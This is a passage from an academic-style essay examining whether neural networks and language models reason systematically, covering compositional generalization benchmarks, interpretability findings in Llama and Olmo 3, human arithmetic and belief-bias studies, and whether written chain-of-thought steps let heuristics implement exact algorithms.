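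Some philosophers give up the condition. Wright (2012) does so in his comments on Boghossian's paper, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily gain by inference. In a later paper, Boghossian himself says that quick inferences like the one about the wet streets seem to involve no explicit state of taking.

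Another option is to say that reasoning is following a rule. Broome (2012) says Boghossian still favors this account, though with some anxiety. It faces a similar regress if following a rule means first consulting it and then inferring what to do. At some point, a reasoner must move from premises to conclusion without consulting a rule, as the tape machine does, so we can't reject an ensemble just because it never consults one.

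Millière and Buckner describe a standard that avoids the regress while keeping the classical emphasis on form. The standard is the "bare inferential transition", Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's term for an automatic step that applies a logical rule to language-like representations, whatever they are about. A neuron that favors results from 150 to 180 doesn't make such a step, because its effect depends on which numbers are in the problem. But the effect of the entry for 6 + 9 in column addition also depends on the numbers, so it is fairer to apply the standard to the whole procedure than to each part.

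## How systematic are neural networks when tested?

If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a network without structured symbols could solve one problem and fail on another made of the same parts. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that a standard transformer can avoid such gaps if it gets enough practice at combining parts. They presented this as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

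### An invented language

Their test uses an invented language in which instructions stand for rows of colored circles. Four words each name a color. Three others are functions: *fep* repeats a color three times, *blicket* puts one color on both sides of another, and *kiki* swaps what comes before it with what comes after it.

| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| dax fep | red, red, red |
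| wif blicket dax | green, red, green |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue, green, red, green |

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then worked out the outputs of 10 new instructions. One color word, *zup*, appeared only by itself in the examples, so people had to combine it with the functions for the first time. They gave exactly the right row of circles 80.7% of the time. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave one circle for each word, as if the function word *fep* were also a color.

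The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In every episode, the network received some examples together with a new instruction and had to produce the output. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Memorizing what *fep* means doesn't help when the meaning keeps changing, so the network has to work it out from the examples. For the test, the researchers froze its connections and gave it a language they had kept out of training.

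When Lake and Baroni sampled the network's answers, 82.4% were right. When the correct output was longer than any in the examples, the network scored 77.8% and people scored 72.5%. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right.

The researchers trained the network to make human-like errors about as often as people do, so its similarity to people is less impressive than it looks. A symbolic model with the correct rules and the same human biases predicted people's answers on this task as well as the network did. The network's perfect score comes from the most systematic of ten training runs.

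Meta-learning greatly reduced errors on part of an older benchmark called SCAN, in which networks translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, "jump" appears only by itself in the training set, and the test includes commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, and the same transformer with meta-learning got 0.22% wrong. But when SCAN required longer outputs than those in training, the meta-learning network got every answer wrong. It also failed completely on new sentence structures in another benchmark.

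### Rules just outside the training range

A test language can be new as a whole and still contain familiar rules. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the functions in 200 of Lake and Baroni's held-out languages with those in training, ignoring which words named them. For 179 of these languages, the network had already practiced the same combination of functions. The network could have memorized these combinations and learned only to match them to new words.

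The network still did badly on some of the held-out languages. On the worst three, it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst one, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "thrice". The only example of "twice" was a color followed by "thrice twice", which produced six circles. That was enough to work out "twice", because other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear.

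Woydt and colleagues tested the version of the network that had learned to imitate human errors, so we should expect some mistakes. But those human errors were mainly giving each word one circle and mixing up the order of a function's inputs, and confusing two with three doesn't look like either.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoided this complication by testing a version trained only on correct answers. Every function in its training had produced between two and eight circles. They replaced "repeat three times" with "repeat *n* times" and varied *n*:

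| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat once, which leaves the color as it is | Failed |
| Repeat 2 to 8 times | Worked, but less reliably for larger numbers |
| Repeat 9 times | Failed |
| Repeat 4 times, in a new network trained without rules of that length | Unreliable |

The decline between two and eight matched how often rules of each length appeared in training. Outside that range, the network failed even when the examples included the instruction and its output, so it only had to copy the output.

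A limit on output length might explain the failure at nine, since the network had never had to produce more than eight circles, but it can't explain the failure at one, or at four in the retrained network. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people who had learned to repeat a color three times and five times would have no trouble with four. That seems very likely, but they didn't test it.

The network also failed on some instructions that used only the original rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 random instructions and tested each with every assignment of words to colors. It got 51 right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

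One of the partial failures has the form *dax blicket zup kiki zup fep*. If *zup* means yellow, the answer is three yellows followed by red, yellow, red. Across all assignments, the network got this right 46% of the time. It scored 62% when the color it had seen only by itself was green and 16% when that color was yellow, though a rule that applies to any color should work equally well for both. Lake suggested by email shuffling the examples, in case their fixed order was causing the problem. Shuffling raised the overall score to 64%, but the scores for different colors still ranged from 41% to 76%.

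Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this failure with the network's success on *zup blicket zup kiki zup fep*, an instruction from the original study. They compare the network to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not the same sentence with other names. The comparison is a little unfair, because the answer to the original instruction is six yellow circles. A network that mixed up the order of the circles would still get it right, so that instruction was a weak test of whether the network could combine the functions.

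### Systematic behavior and systematic representations

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a perfect score wouldn't have met the classical challenge. Someone who had memorized all four sentences of a language that has only four would behave perfectly systematically, but memorization wouldn't explain why no speaker of that language knew only three of the sentences.

Vegner and colleagues treat systematic representations as a competence that a model's performance may not reveal. In one experiment they discuss, a transformer's internal state contained the variables it needed to handle new combinations, but the model didn't use them and failed.

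Most benchmarks measure only behavior, because a score on a set of questions requires no access to the model's insides. They may also demand less than they seem to. In 1994, Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity according to how a test sentence differs from the training sentences:

- Weak systematicity means handling new combinations of words when each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position.
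- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with clauses inside them.
- Strong systematicity means handling words in positions where they never appeared in training.

A model that has seen "Mary" only as the object of a sentence needs strong systematicity to understand "Mary loves John". Vegner and colleagues suspect that one version of SCAN tests only weak systematicity, although it can leave out 98% of the training examples. Even then, each test command without an "and" appears in training about eight times on average, usually as part of a longer command.

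Low scores can also be misleading. Researchers revised COGS, a benchmark in which models translate sentences into logical formulas, by removing irrelevant symbols and changing the numbering of variables. The formulas kept their meanings, but the same kinds of models did much better on new sentence structures. Their earlier failures must have come partly from the format.

Large language models pose a further problem, because researchers usually don't know which sentences were in the training data. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

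### Roles and fillers in Llama

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked directly for systematic representations in Llama3-70B, one of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics for arithmetic. The model had to continue a pattern of words. For example, after "cat tree cat" and "pen moon pen", it should complete "lamp sky" with "lamp". This pattern is called ABA. The task also used ABB, in which the second word repeats. The researchers chose the words at random, so associations between them couldn't help, and the model was right 95% of the time.

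They propose that three groups of attention heads work in sequence. The first group labels each word by its role in the pattern, A or B. The second uses the examples to predict which role comes next, and the third finds the word with that role in the unfinished line.

To test this, Yang and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Pattern | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
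| cat tree cat / pen moon pen / lamp sky | ABA | lamp |
| tree cat cat / moon pen pen / sky lamp | ABB | lamp |

They copied the activity of heads in the first or second group from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If those heads carried the word "lamp", the answer should stay the same. If they carried the role B, the model should favor "sky", the second word of the ABA prompt's unfinished line. The scores shifted toward "sky", which isn't the right answer to either prompt.

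The researchers also switched off heads, starting with the most important. For each of the three groups, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect.

This is good evidence for something like variables, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought reasoning needs. But these variables aren't perfectly abstract, because the heads that represent roles also carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the subject of an argument affects how well models reason about it. They tested only two patterns of three words each. The same model may use roles and fillers for patterns and a heuristic ensemble for 226 − 68, so we can't infer from either finding how it reasons in general.

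### Symbols as a description of the problem

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Lake and four colleagues, including Taylor Webb, who also worked on the Llama study, argue more broadly that the ability to recombine ideas is no longer good evidence for symbols at Marr's algorithmic level, in people or in machines. Cognitive scientists used to treat this ability as evidence that human thought runs on symbols, but neural networks now show much of the same ability. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares. The paper still gives symbols a role at the computational level, as descriptions of problems that minds and networks solve approximately.

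The paper cites the meta-learning study in support but doesn't respond directly to its critics. It acknowledges that networks remain less systematic than people. For instance, a misspelling or a change of tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

The argument is convincing against anyone who infers symbols from behavior alone. It doesn't show that the underlying process lacks symbols, and the roles that Yang and colleagues found in Llama are a reason to think that some processes have them. The paper allows for this possibility and calls for more research on what happens inside networks. It also accepts that networks have shown these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. A classicist could reply that networks get their systematicity from human minds, whose own systematicity still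 needs explaining.

### School problems with new names and numbers

In 2024, GSM-Symbolic became a commonly cited benchmark in arguments that language models don't reason. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school math problems from a public collection and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. A general method for solving a problem about buying pens should work regardless of who buys them or how many they buy. The 25 models tested tended to do worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning abilities.

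Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One of the other four, phi-2, no longer did worse on the variants when it could write a program and have a computer do the calculation.

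A drop that isn't significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems for comparison. But these results undermine the claim that models in general failed because they had memorized the originals. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns.

They also argue that trouble with large numbers shouldn't count as a reasoning error. That is reasonable when testing whether a model understands the story about the pens. But errors that grow with the size of the numbers are important evidence about whether it has an algorithm for arithmetic, because column addition works for numbers of any length.

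Newer models handle rewording well. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) rewrote 100 problems in thousands of ways and tested four models. The scores below are for the two strongest, both from 2025. Scores on the rewritten problems give more weight to versions that differ more from the original text.

| Version of the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
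|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Reworded | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| With irrelevant sentences added | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| With conflicting instructions added | 87.1% | 74.0% |

The irrelevant sentences are notable because Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that one irrelevant clause could cut a model's accuracy by up to 65%. But Golsefid kept the original numbers, so the results don't show how these models handle new numbers.

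When a problem rested on an impossible premise, both models and GPT-4o mini flagged the impossibility only 7% to 8% of the time, and usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have encouraged this. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the models identified more than 90% of the problems that left out essential information. We would expect Golsefid's result if a familiar kind of question triggers a familiar calculation without a check that it makes sense.

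### Is "systematic enough" an answer?

Graded cues can produce perfectly systematic behavior, as in small networks that add numbers modulo 59. Their success depends on having parts that they use for every sum.

The meta-learning network seems to reuse its parts less widely. If it had learned "repeat" and "how many times" separately, leaving four repetitions out of training should have done little harm. Its results look more like those of a system with a separate rule for each number of repetitions, each as strong as the practice it received. A heuristic ensemble can be unsystematic in this way, but neither group of critics looked inside the network to check.

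If better training removed these gaps, a defender of networks could say that networks are at least as systematic as people. That would be a good answer to anyone who doubts that networks can match human performance, but Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds with gaps don't occur at all. As Woydt and colleagues point out, one systematic network wouldn't contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that someone could build one. A training method that reliably produced systematic networks would be a much more serious challenge.

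By that standard, the evidence so far is weak. Lake and Baroni's perfect score came from the best of ten runs, and small changes to the training had large effects. The network struggled to generalize at all when Goodale and Mascarenhas made all rule lengths from two to eight equally common, a change one might expect to help.

However, the classical side can't demand a strict guarantee, because symbolic systems can have gaps too, as Goodale and Mascarenhas accept. Networks would be systematic by default if ordinary training consistently produced shared parts across runs, without carefully chosen examples.

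Whether a particular network executes an algorithm is a different question from why networks in general are systematic. If one training run produces a network that adds every pair of numbers correctly, using the same parts for every sum, the failure of the next run doesn't change how the first network adds.

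## If people also reason with heuristics, is it a double standard to deny that models reason?

Some critics doubt that language models really reason, because models sometimes rely on simple heuristics and do better with common numbers than with rare ones. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, reply that people rely on heuristics and do better with familiar material too. Written out as an argument, the charge of a double standard is:

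1. People often solve problems with a mixture of strategies, some of them unreliable.
2. We call this reasoning.
3. So the fact that a language model uses such a mixture doesn't show that it isn't reasoning.

This conclusion removes one objection and doesn't address any others. The stronger conclusion, that models reason if people do, also requires that the mixture inside a model be the same kind of thing as the mixture in a person, which is much harder to support.

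### How people add

Psychologists once thought that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". Sums should then take longer as the smaller number increases, and children's average times fitted this prediction in both Europe and North America.

*Transitions in Strategy Choices* describes a 1987 study in which Siegler asked children how they had solved each sum. They reported five strategies, including counting from one, recalling the answer and breaking the sum into easier ones, and most children used at least three. The children counted up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

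The children's solution times support what they said. When they reported counting up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in their times. It explained less than 40% when they reported any other strategy. Earlier researchers had seen a single procedure because they averaged over several, and researchers who look for one circuit in a language model can make the same mistake.

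Adults mix strategies too. For 6 + 9, some people move 1 from the 6 to the 9 and add 5 and 10. Young adults report breaking up sums this way more often when the total is over 10. Psychologists still disagree about whether adults recall the answers to the easiest sums, such as 3 + 2, or count so fast that it feels like recall.

People do use a mixture of strategies, but a child adding two numbers picks one strategy at a time, and each strategy produces a complete answer. A heuristic ensemble instead sums the outputs of many partial rules. One of the child's strategies, counting up from the larger number, is an algorithm that gives the right total for any two whole numbers if the child doesn't miscount.

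The closest human parallel is recall. In Siegler's computer simulation of how children add, each sum has links of different strengths to several possible answers, such as 6, 7, 8 and 9 for 5 + 3. For 2 + 1, the link to 3 has 80% of the total strength, so the simulation retrieves 3 in 80% of its attempts. These strengths look a little like a model's logits, but they come from past answers to the same sum, while a neuron for "ends in 8" contributes to thousands of different sums. The simulation also rejects an answer whose link is too weak and chooses a strategy again, possibly counting. A language model can't start again like this within one forward pass.

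### When belief and logic disagree

The best-known evidence that people's beliefs interfere with their logic comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard's *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). They asked students at Plymouth Polytechnic whether conclusions followed from short arguments, most of them set in prose passages. One argument was roughly that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things aren't cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because both premises could hold even if every addictive thing were a cigarette.

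The table shows how many students accepted each kind of argument:

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones in every experiment, so logic did make a difference. But when logic and belief conflicted, they were right only 27%, 48% and 43% of the time in the three experiments, which is below chance.

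The same person seems to follow logic on one occasion and belief on the next, rather than always following one or the other. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and slightly different forms. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, nine also accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other.

In the second experiment, 48 of the students also explained their answers. Of the 29 who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. It seems natural to say that the 24 reasoned from the premises, but less natural to say this of a student who accepts a conclusion because it is true and makes up a justification afterward. Evans and colleagues think this sometimes happened.

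We can therefore call the students reasoners without holding that they reasoned their way to every answer. A critic of language models can then say, without a double standard, that neither a student's answer from belief nor a model's answer from heuristics is reasoning. If reasoning has to follow a rule that works whatever the subject, most of these students reasoned only some of the time, which seems acceptable. But a criterion that requires a reasoner never to let the subject matter affect the answer is too strong, because hardly anyone in the experiments would meet it.

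### Are heuristics mistakes?

In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made heuristics famous as an explanation of error. They accepted that heuristics are often useful, but they designed problems on which heuristics lead people to wrong answers. In one, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A taxi is involved in an accident, and a witness who identifies taxi colors correctly 80% of the time says it was blue. Many people conclude that the probability it was blue is 80%. But out of 100 taxis, this witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, and also 17 of the 85 green ones. The probability is therefore 12 out of 29, or about 41%.

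People who answer 80% ignore how rare blue taxis are, an error called base-rate neglect. Lampinen and colleagues note that this neglect depends heavily on how researchers set up the problem, and that several studies found the opposite error.

Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that heuristics are often the rational choice. For example, someone who recognizes only one of two cities can guess that the one they recognize is larger, which tends to work because people hear more about large cities. On this view, we should judge a heuristic by how well it suits the situations where people use it.

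The two sides disagree about how well people reason, but neither concludes that people who use heuristics don't reason at all. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects still reasoned about taxis, though badly. Both views therefore support the modest version of the double-standard charge. Gigerenzer's view might also help defend models, since training could fit a model's heuristics to the problems it is usually given, but this defense works better for guesses about cities than for sums. A rule that works on common sums and fails on rare ones isn't a sensible response to uncertainty, because the rare sums have definite answers too.

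### The same puzzles for people and models

Lampinen and colleagues gave three kinds of logic problem to people and to language models including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. In the easiest kind, people and models had to work out what follows if, for example, puddles are bigger than seas. Both usually gave the logical answer, that seas are smaller than puddles, and belief had no detectable effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms, both did better when the logical answer was also the believable one. Their main error, as in the Plymouth experiments, was to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

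The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. You need to turn over D and 7 to test the rule, because a 7 with D on its back would break it. Many people choose the 3, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. The task becomes easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most people then correctly choose beer and 16.

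In this study, people did no better than chance overall, but the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules like the one about drinking. The models did better than people overall. They also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are out of date. But Bertolazzi and colleagues found the same bias in later models. When belief and logic conflicted, Qwen2.5-32B did better than the Plymouth students, though on different syllogisms.

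### Do similar errors mean similar mechanisms?

A pattern of shared errors is better evidence about the mechanism than one shared error, which is weak evidence. Lampinen and colleagues also found that, on the comparisons and the syllogisms, models were less confident about the problems that people took longer to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and whether the answers were right.

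This makes it less likely that the similarity is a coincidence, but it could arise in at least two ways. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may copy people's mistakes. Or people and models may each have learned to favor believable conclusions because most of what they encounter is believable. Favoring such conclusions would then help people to be right and models to predict the next word. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing the training data to find out which of its features produce the bias. Neither explanation requires people and models to go through the same internal steps.

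The errors on the card problem also differ in detail. People tended to choose D and 3, the two cards the rule mentions. The models did this less, but more often chose a card like F, which is irrelevant to the rule. This difference is uncertain, because scoring the models' answers differently made some of their errors look more human.

Psychologists can't infer the mechanism from people's errors either. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations of why logic affects people's judgments more when a conclusion is unbelievable. Either people check the logic only if they don't like the conclusion, or they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. These explanations attribute different processes to the same students. If decades of data on human errors left this question open, a similar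 error rate in a language model can't show that the model works as people do.

Systems can also agree on ordinary cases for different reasons. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, discusses image-recognition networks that label ordinary photographs about as accurately as people. When researchers showed such networks a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, most labeled it "elephant", while people see a cat. The networks had relied on texture. Ordinary photographs don't reveal this because the cats in them usually have both the shape and the fur of a cat.

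With language models, researchers can intervene on the mechanism as well as compare errors. In GPT-2, for example, Kim and colleagues found that beliefs interfere with a circuit for syllogisms. Millière and Buckner suggest that we can understand human content effects in a similar way, as associations that help or hinder a more general kind of inference. If so, the processes in people and GPT-2 would be similar. But the evidence for people is still mostly behavioral, and GPT-2's circuit may itself be a heuristic.

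### Can people fall back on the exact rule?

A critic can accept all of this and still see an important difference. People who use heuristics can often also learn the exact rule, state it, apply it when accuracy matters, and notice and correct a slip. A shopper who estimates that 36 and 59 come to about 100 can work out that the total is 95 if the cashier asks for exact change.

We call the shopper a reasoner partly because of what she could do if she had to. This is the best reply to the charge of a double standard, because it explains why we forgive people's mistakes without implying that mistakes never matter.

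But people often fail to apply rules they know. In one study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than half of the abstract card problems right, though they surely knew that "if D then 3" means the same as "if not 3 then not D". Instructions don't reliably help either. In the first experiment of *Debiasing by instruction*, belief bias persisted even though the researchers had stressed that a conclusion must follow necessarily. This result contrasted with that of an earlier experiment by Newstead and colleagues.

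People can also be wrong about which rule they used. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave nine children aged 4 and 5 about 30 sessions of addition problems. Seven discovered how to count up from the larger number, but some of them said they had counted from one when the researchers had heard them start at the larger number. Claude made a similar mistake when it reported carrying a 1. If a false report doesn't show that a child can't reason, it doesn't show that Claude can't either.

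Correction also doesn't require a part of the mind that knows the rule and supervises the rest. Siegler's simulation of multiplication got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten attempts, but by the end of its training it was right 99% of the time. It had no process for inspecting its own methods, just another method, repeated addition, which made mistakes but produced 72 more often than any other number. Each time it gave 72, the link between 8 × 9 and 72 grew stronger.

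The simulation could recover because it had a second way to reach the answer and learned from the result. In a single forward pass, a trained language model can't go back and count, and its connections stay fixed. So the critic is right that the shopper differs from Llama3-8B answering 226 − 68 in one token, even if both start from heuristics.

### Which mistakes are only slips?

If we say that the mathematicians knew the rule but failed to use it, we are distinguishing competence from performance. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should make this distinction for both. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers show them an unsupported object floating in a puppet show, they stare longer, as if surprised. They may know that things fall and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

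Allowing for performance limits doesn't always favor the weaker performer. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases, but not the grammar. Because he didn't need to speak, his failure was stronger evidence that he lacked the ability to learn grammar. Similarly, nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone concludes that no mere performance limit explains this failure.

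In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models and describe two ways of judging them unfairly. One is to assume that every failure shows a lack of competence. For example, one study found that people were better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, models did at least as well as people.

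Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. They judge competence by how general and flexible the computation is. If a model learned a general way of adding that no human uses, they would still call it competent at addition. They wouldn't say this of a model that relied on a huge lookup table, because it couldn't handle sums that aren't in the table.

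A heuristic ensemble falls between these two examples. It handles many sums that a table wouldn't contain, but it may fail on others. So doubting that Llama3-8B has a general method for adding isn't chauvinism, as long as the doubt rests on sums its rules don't cover. But it would be chauvinism to reject an ensemble merely for not carrying digits as children do if it got every sum in its domain right.

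Millière and Rathkopf suggest that we can tell whether a model's mistake is a slip by looking at which parts of the system caused it. If those parts play no role when the system succeeds, the mistake is more like one caused by nervousness in an exam than one caused by ignorance. Their clearest case is a small network that learned a general method for modular addition. For a while, it still gave wrong answers to new sums because answers it had memorized earlier interfered with the method. The errors went away once further training removed the memorized answers.

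By this test, only some of Llama3-8B's errors look like slips. The model solves many multiplications in Python code that it fails in ordinary symbols, so those failures can't come from an inability to multiply the numbers. But Nikankin and colleagues found that some errors may arise because the heuristic neurons support the right answer slightly too weakly. The same neurons produce the right answer on other sums, so these errors come from the method itself.

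We need independent evidence that a constraint caused an error before we excuse it. Otherwise, we could excuse every error and say that a lookup table with a hundred misprints is perfectly competent at addition and merely performs badly. The best evidence is that the errors disappear when someone removes the constraint. Many people who can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads can do it with pencil and paper, which is good evidence that memory was the problem.

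The same strict standard has to apply to people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that researchers often overlook people's mistakes when assessing their competence at grammar, but expect near-perfect scores from models. It calls this bias "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for comparing other minds with an inflated picture of our own. One remedy is to excuse models for the same kinds of interference that we excuse in people. The other is to accept that people's competence may be closer to their performance than linguists have assumed, and count both people's and models' errors.

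Either remedy requires comparing people and models under similar conditions. A forward pass gives the model no chance to check its work, so the fairest comparison is with a person's snap answer. Under time pressure, adults also make errors such as 8 × 4 = 28 or 36, which are the right answers to 7 × 4 and 9 × 4. Nobody concludes from this that they can't multiply, because we know they can answer correctly with more time. To find out whether a model's errors should be excused for the same reason, we have to give it more time too, by letting it write out its steps.

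## Does writing out the steps turn heuristics into an algorithm?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can then read back. In column addition, for example, each forward pass could still be a heuristic ensemble, while the written steps follow the standard algorithm and record the carry. If so, a model could execute an exact algorithm using heuristics, as long as they are good enough for one small step at a time.

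### Keeping the carry on the page

The sum 3,647 + 2,358 is awkward to do in one go. The tens digits add up to 9 and so do the hundreds digits, so the carry from 7 + 8 runs through every column. A model that answers at once, one digit at a time, has to take that carry into account before it writes the first digit of 6,005. If it works from right to left on the page, each step is small:

| Column | What the model reads | What it writes |
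|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 and 8 | 15, so 5 and carry 1 |
| Tens | 4, 5 and the carry | 10, so 0 and carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 6, 3 and the carry | 10, so 0 and carry 1 |
| Thousands | 3, 2 and the carry | 6 |

Each row adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible cases. If a heuristic ensemble gets all 200 right, and the model also picks the right digits and moves one column left each time, the written procedure is exact for numbers of any length that fit in the model's input. This is true even though each rule in the ensemble would be unreliable alone. People do something similar when they add on paper, recalling 4 + 5 from memory and following the written method for the rest.

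Researchers could check all 200 cases. It is harder to guarantee that the model picks the right digits, especially in long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* traced many of the mistakes frontier models make on long sums to misaligned digits.

### What one pass can't do

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. Only the board carries over from one interval to the next, just as only the text carries over from one forward pass to the next.

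Llama3-8B has 32 layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A result that first appears in layer 30 can therefore reach only the last two layers, however much work remains. If the model outputs the result as a token, that token enters at the first layer on the next pass, and all 32 layers can build on it.

A treasure hunt illustrates this limit better than addition does, because a carry-lookahead adder can work out all the carries in a few parallel steps. If each of 100 notes gives only the location of the next, there is no obvious way to reach the last note without following the others in order. Levy and colleagues cite proofs that written tokens increase what a transformer can compute, at least for specific constructions. These proofs show what a suitable transformer could do, but training may not produce one.

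Writing out the steps does help real models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models struggled to perform more than a few steps in one turn without a chain of thought, and managed many more with one. But written mistakes stay in the text, and models in that study made more errors when their earlier ones were still there. Removing the history helped.

### Carries inside Olmo 3

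If a model follows column addition, changing a carry should change the next digit. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for such a carry inside Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model whose developers released copies from three successive stages of training. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally through reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify.

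Dalton trained simple classifiers to read carries from the internal activity of the model's first and final versions. At the end of the prompt, the classifiers were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written steps, they were right only 57% to 61% of the time. The drop could mean that the written steps already contained the carry, so the model didn't need to keep it in its internal activity. But the model may also have been processing a different column at that point.

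The swaps came next. In 1,233 + 2,415 = 3,648, nothing carries into the tens, but in 4,129 + 3,539, a 1 does. A successful swap would copy only that carry into the first sum, which should change just the tens digit of the answer, making it 3,658.

Dalton tried this in three ways:

- Pushing the model's state along the direction that the classifier used for carries had no more effect than pushing it in random directions.
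- A second method learned from 1,024 pairs of problems which part of the activity to swap. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases in the first version and 12.5% in the final one.
- Activation patching replaced the activity at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation, in one late layer. It never produced the predicted answer on 64 pairs.

Olmo 3 could still have a carry that these searches missed. The learned swap did almost as badly on the pairs that Dalton used to choose its settings (3.1% and 9.4%), so the search never found a swap that worked. That could be because no carry variable exists or because the method searched poorly. Patching also left the text and the digits of the sum unchanged, so the model could have reread the carry or recomputed it. And if models estimate carries as a continuous quantity, as Wen and colleagues propose, a swap designed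 for a carry of 0 or 1 might fail.

Baeumel and colleagues shifted the first digit of Gemma 2 9B's answer by patching neurons that respond to the tens, so researchers can sometimes intervene on a model's internal carries. Dalton's results are therefore evidence against a simple carry stored in one place in Olmo 3, but they leave open whether the model follows column addition in some other form.

### Written steps after reinforcement learning

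The experiments on Olmo 3's written steps gave more positive results. Dalton compared accuracy with and without them on sums of two, four and six digits:

| Version of the model | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| After learning from preferences | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the last version's gain was statistically significant, and it wasn't significantly larger than the first version's. The comparison also leaves out any sum the model didn't finish. The last version sometimes never stopped writing, so its scores cover only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums.

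Dalton also gave each version steps that another version had written. The final version's steps led to more right answers whichever version read them. On 100 shorter sums, the first version got 96% right with the final version's steps and 89% with its own. The final version got 95% right with its own steps and 91% with the first version's. So later training seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than how it uses written steps. But both versions got at least 98% of those sums right with no written steps, so they didn't need them for sums this short.

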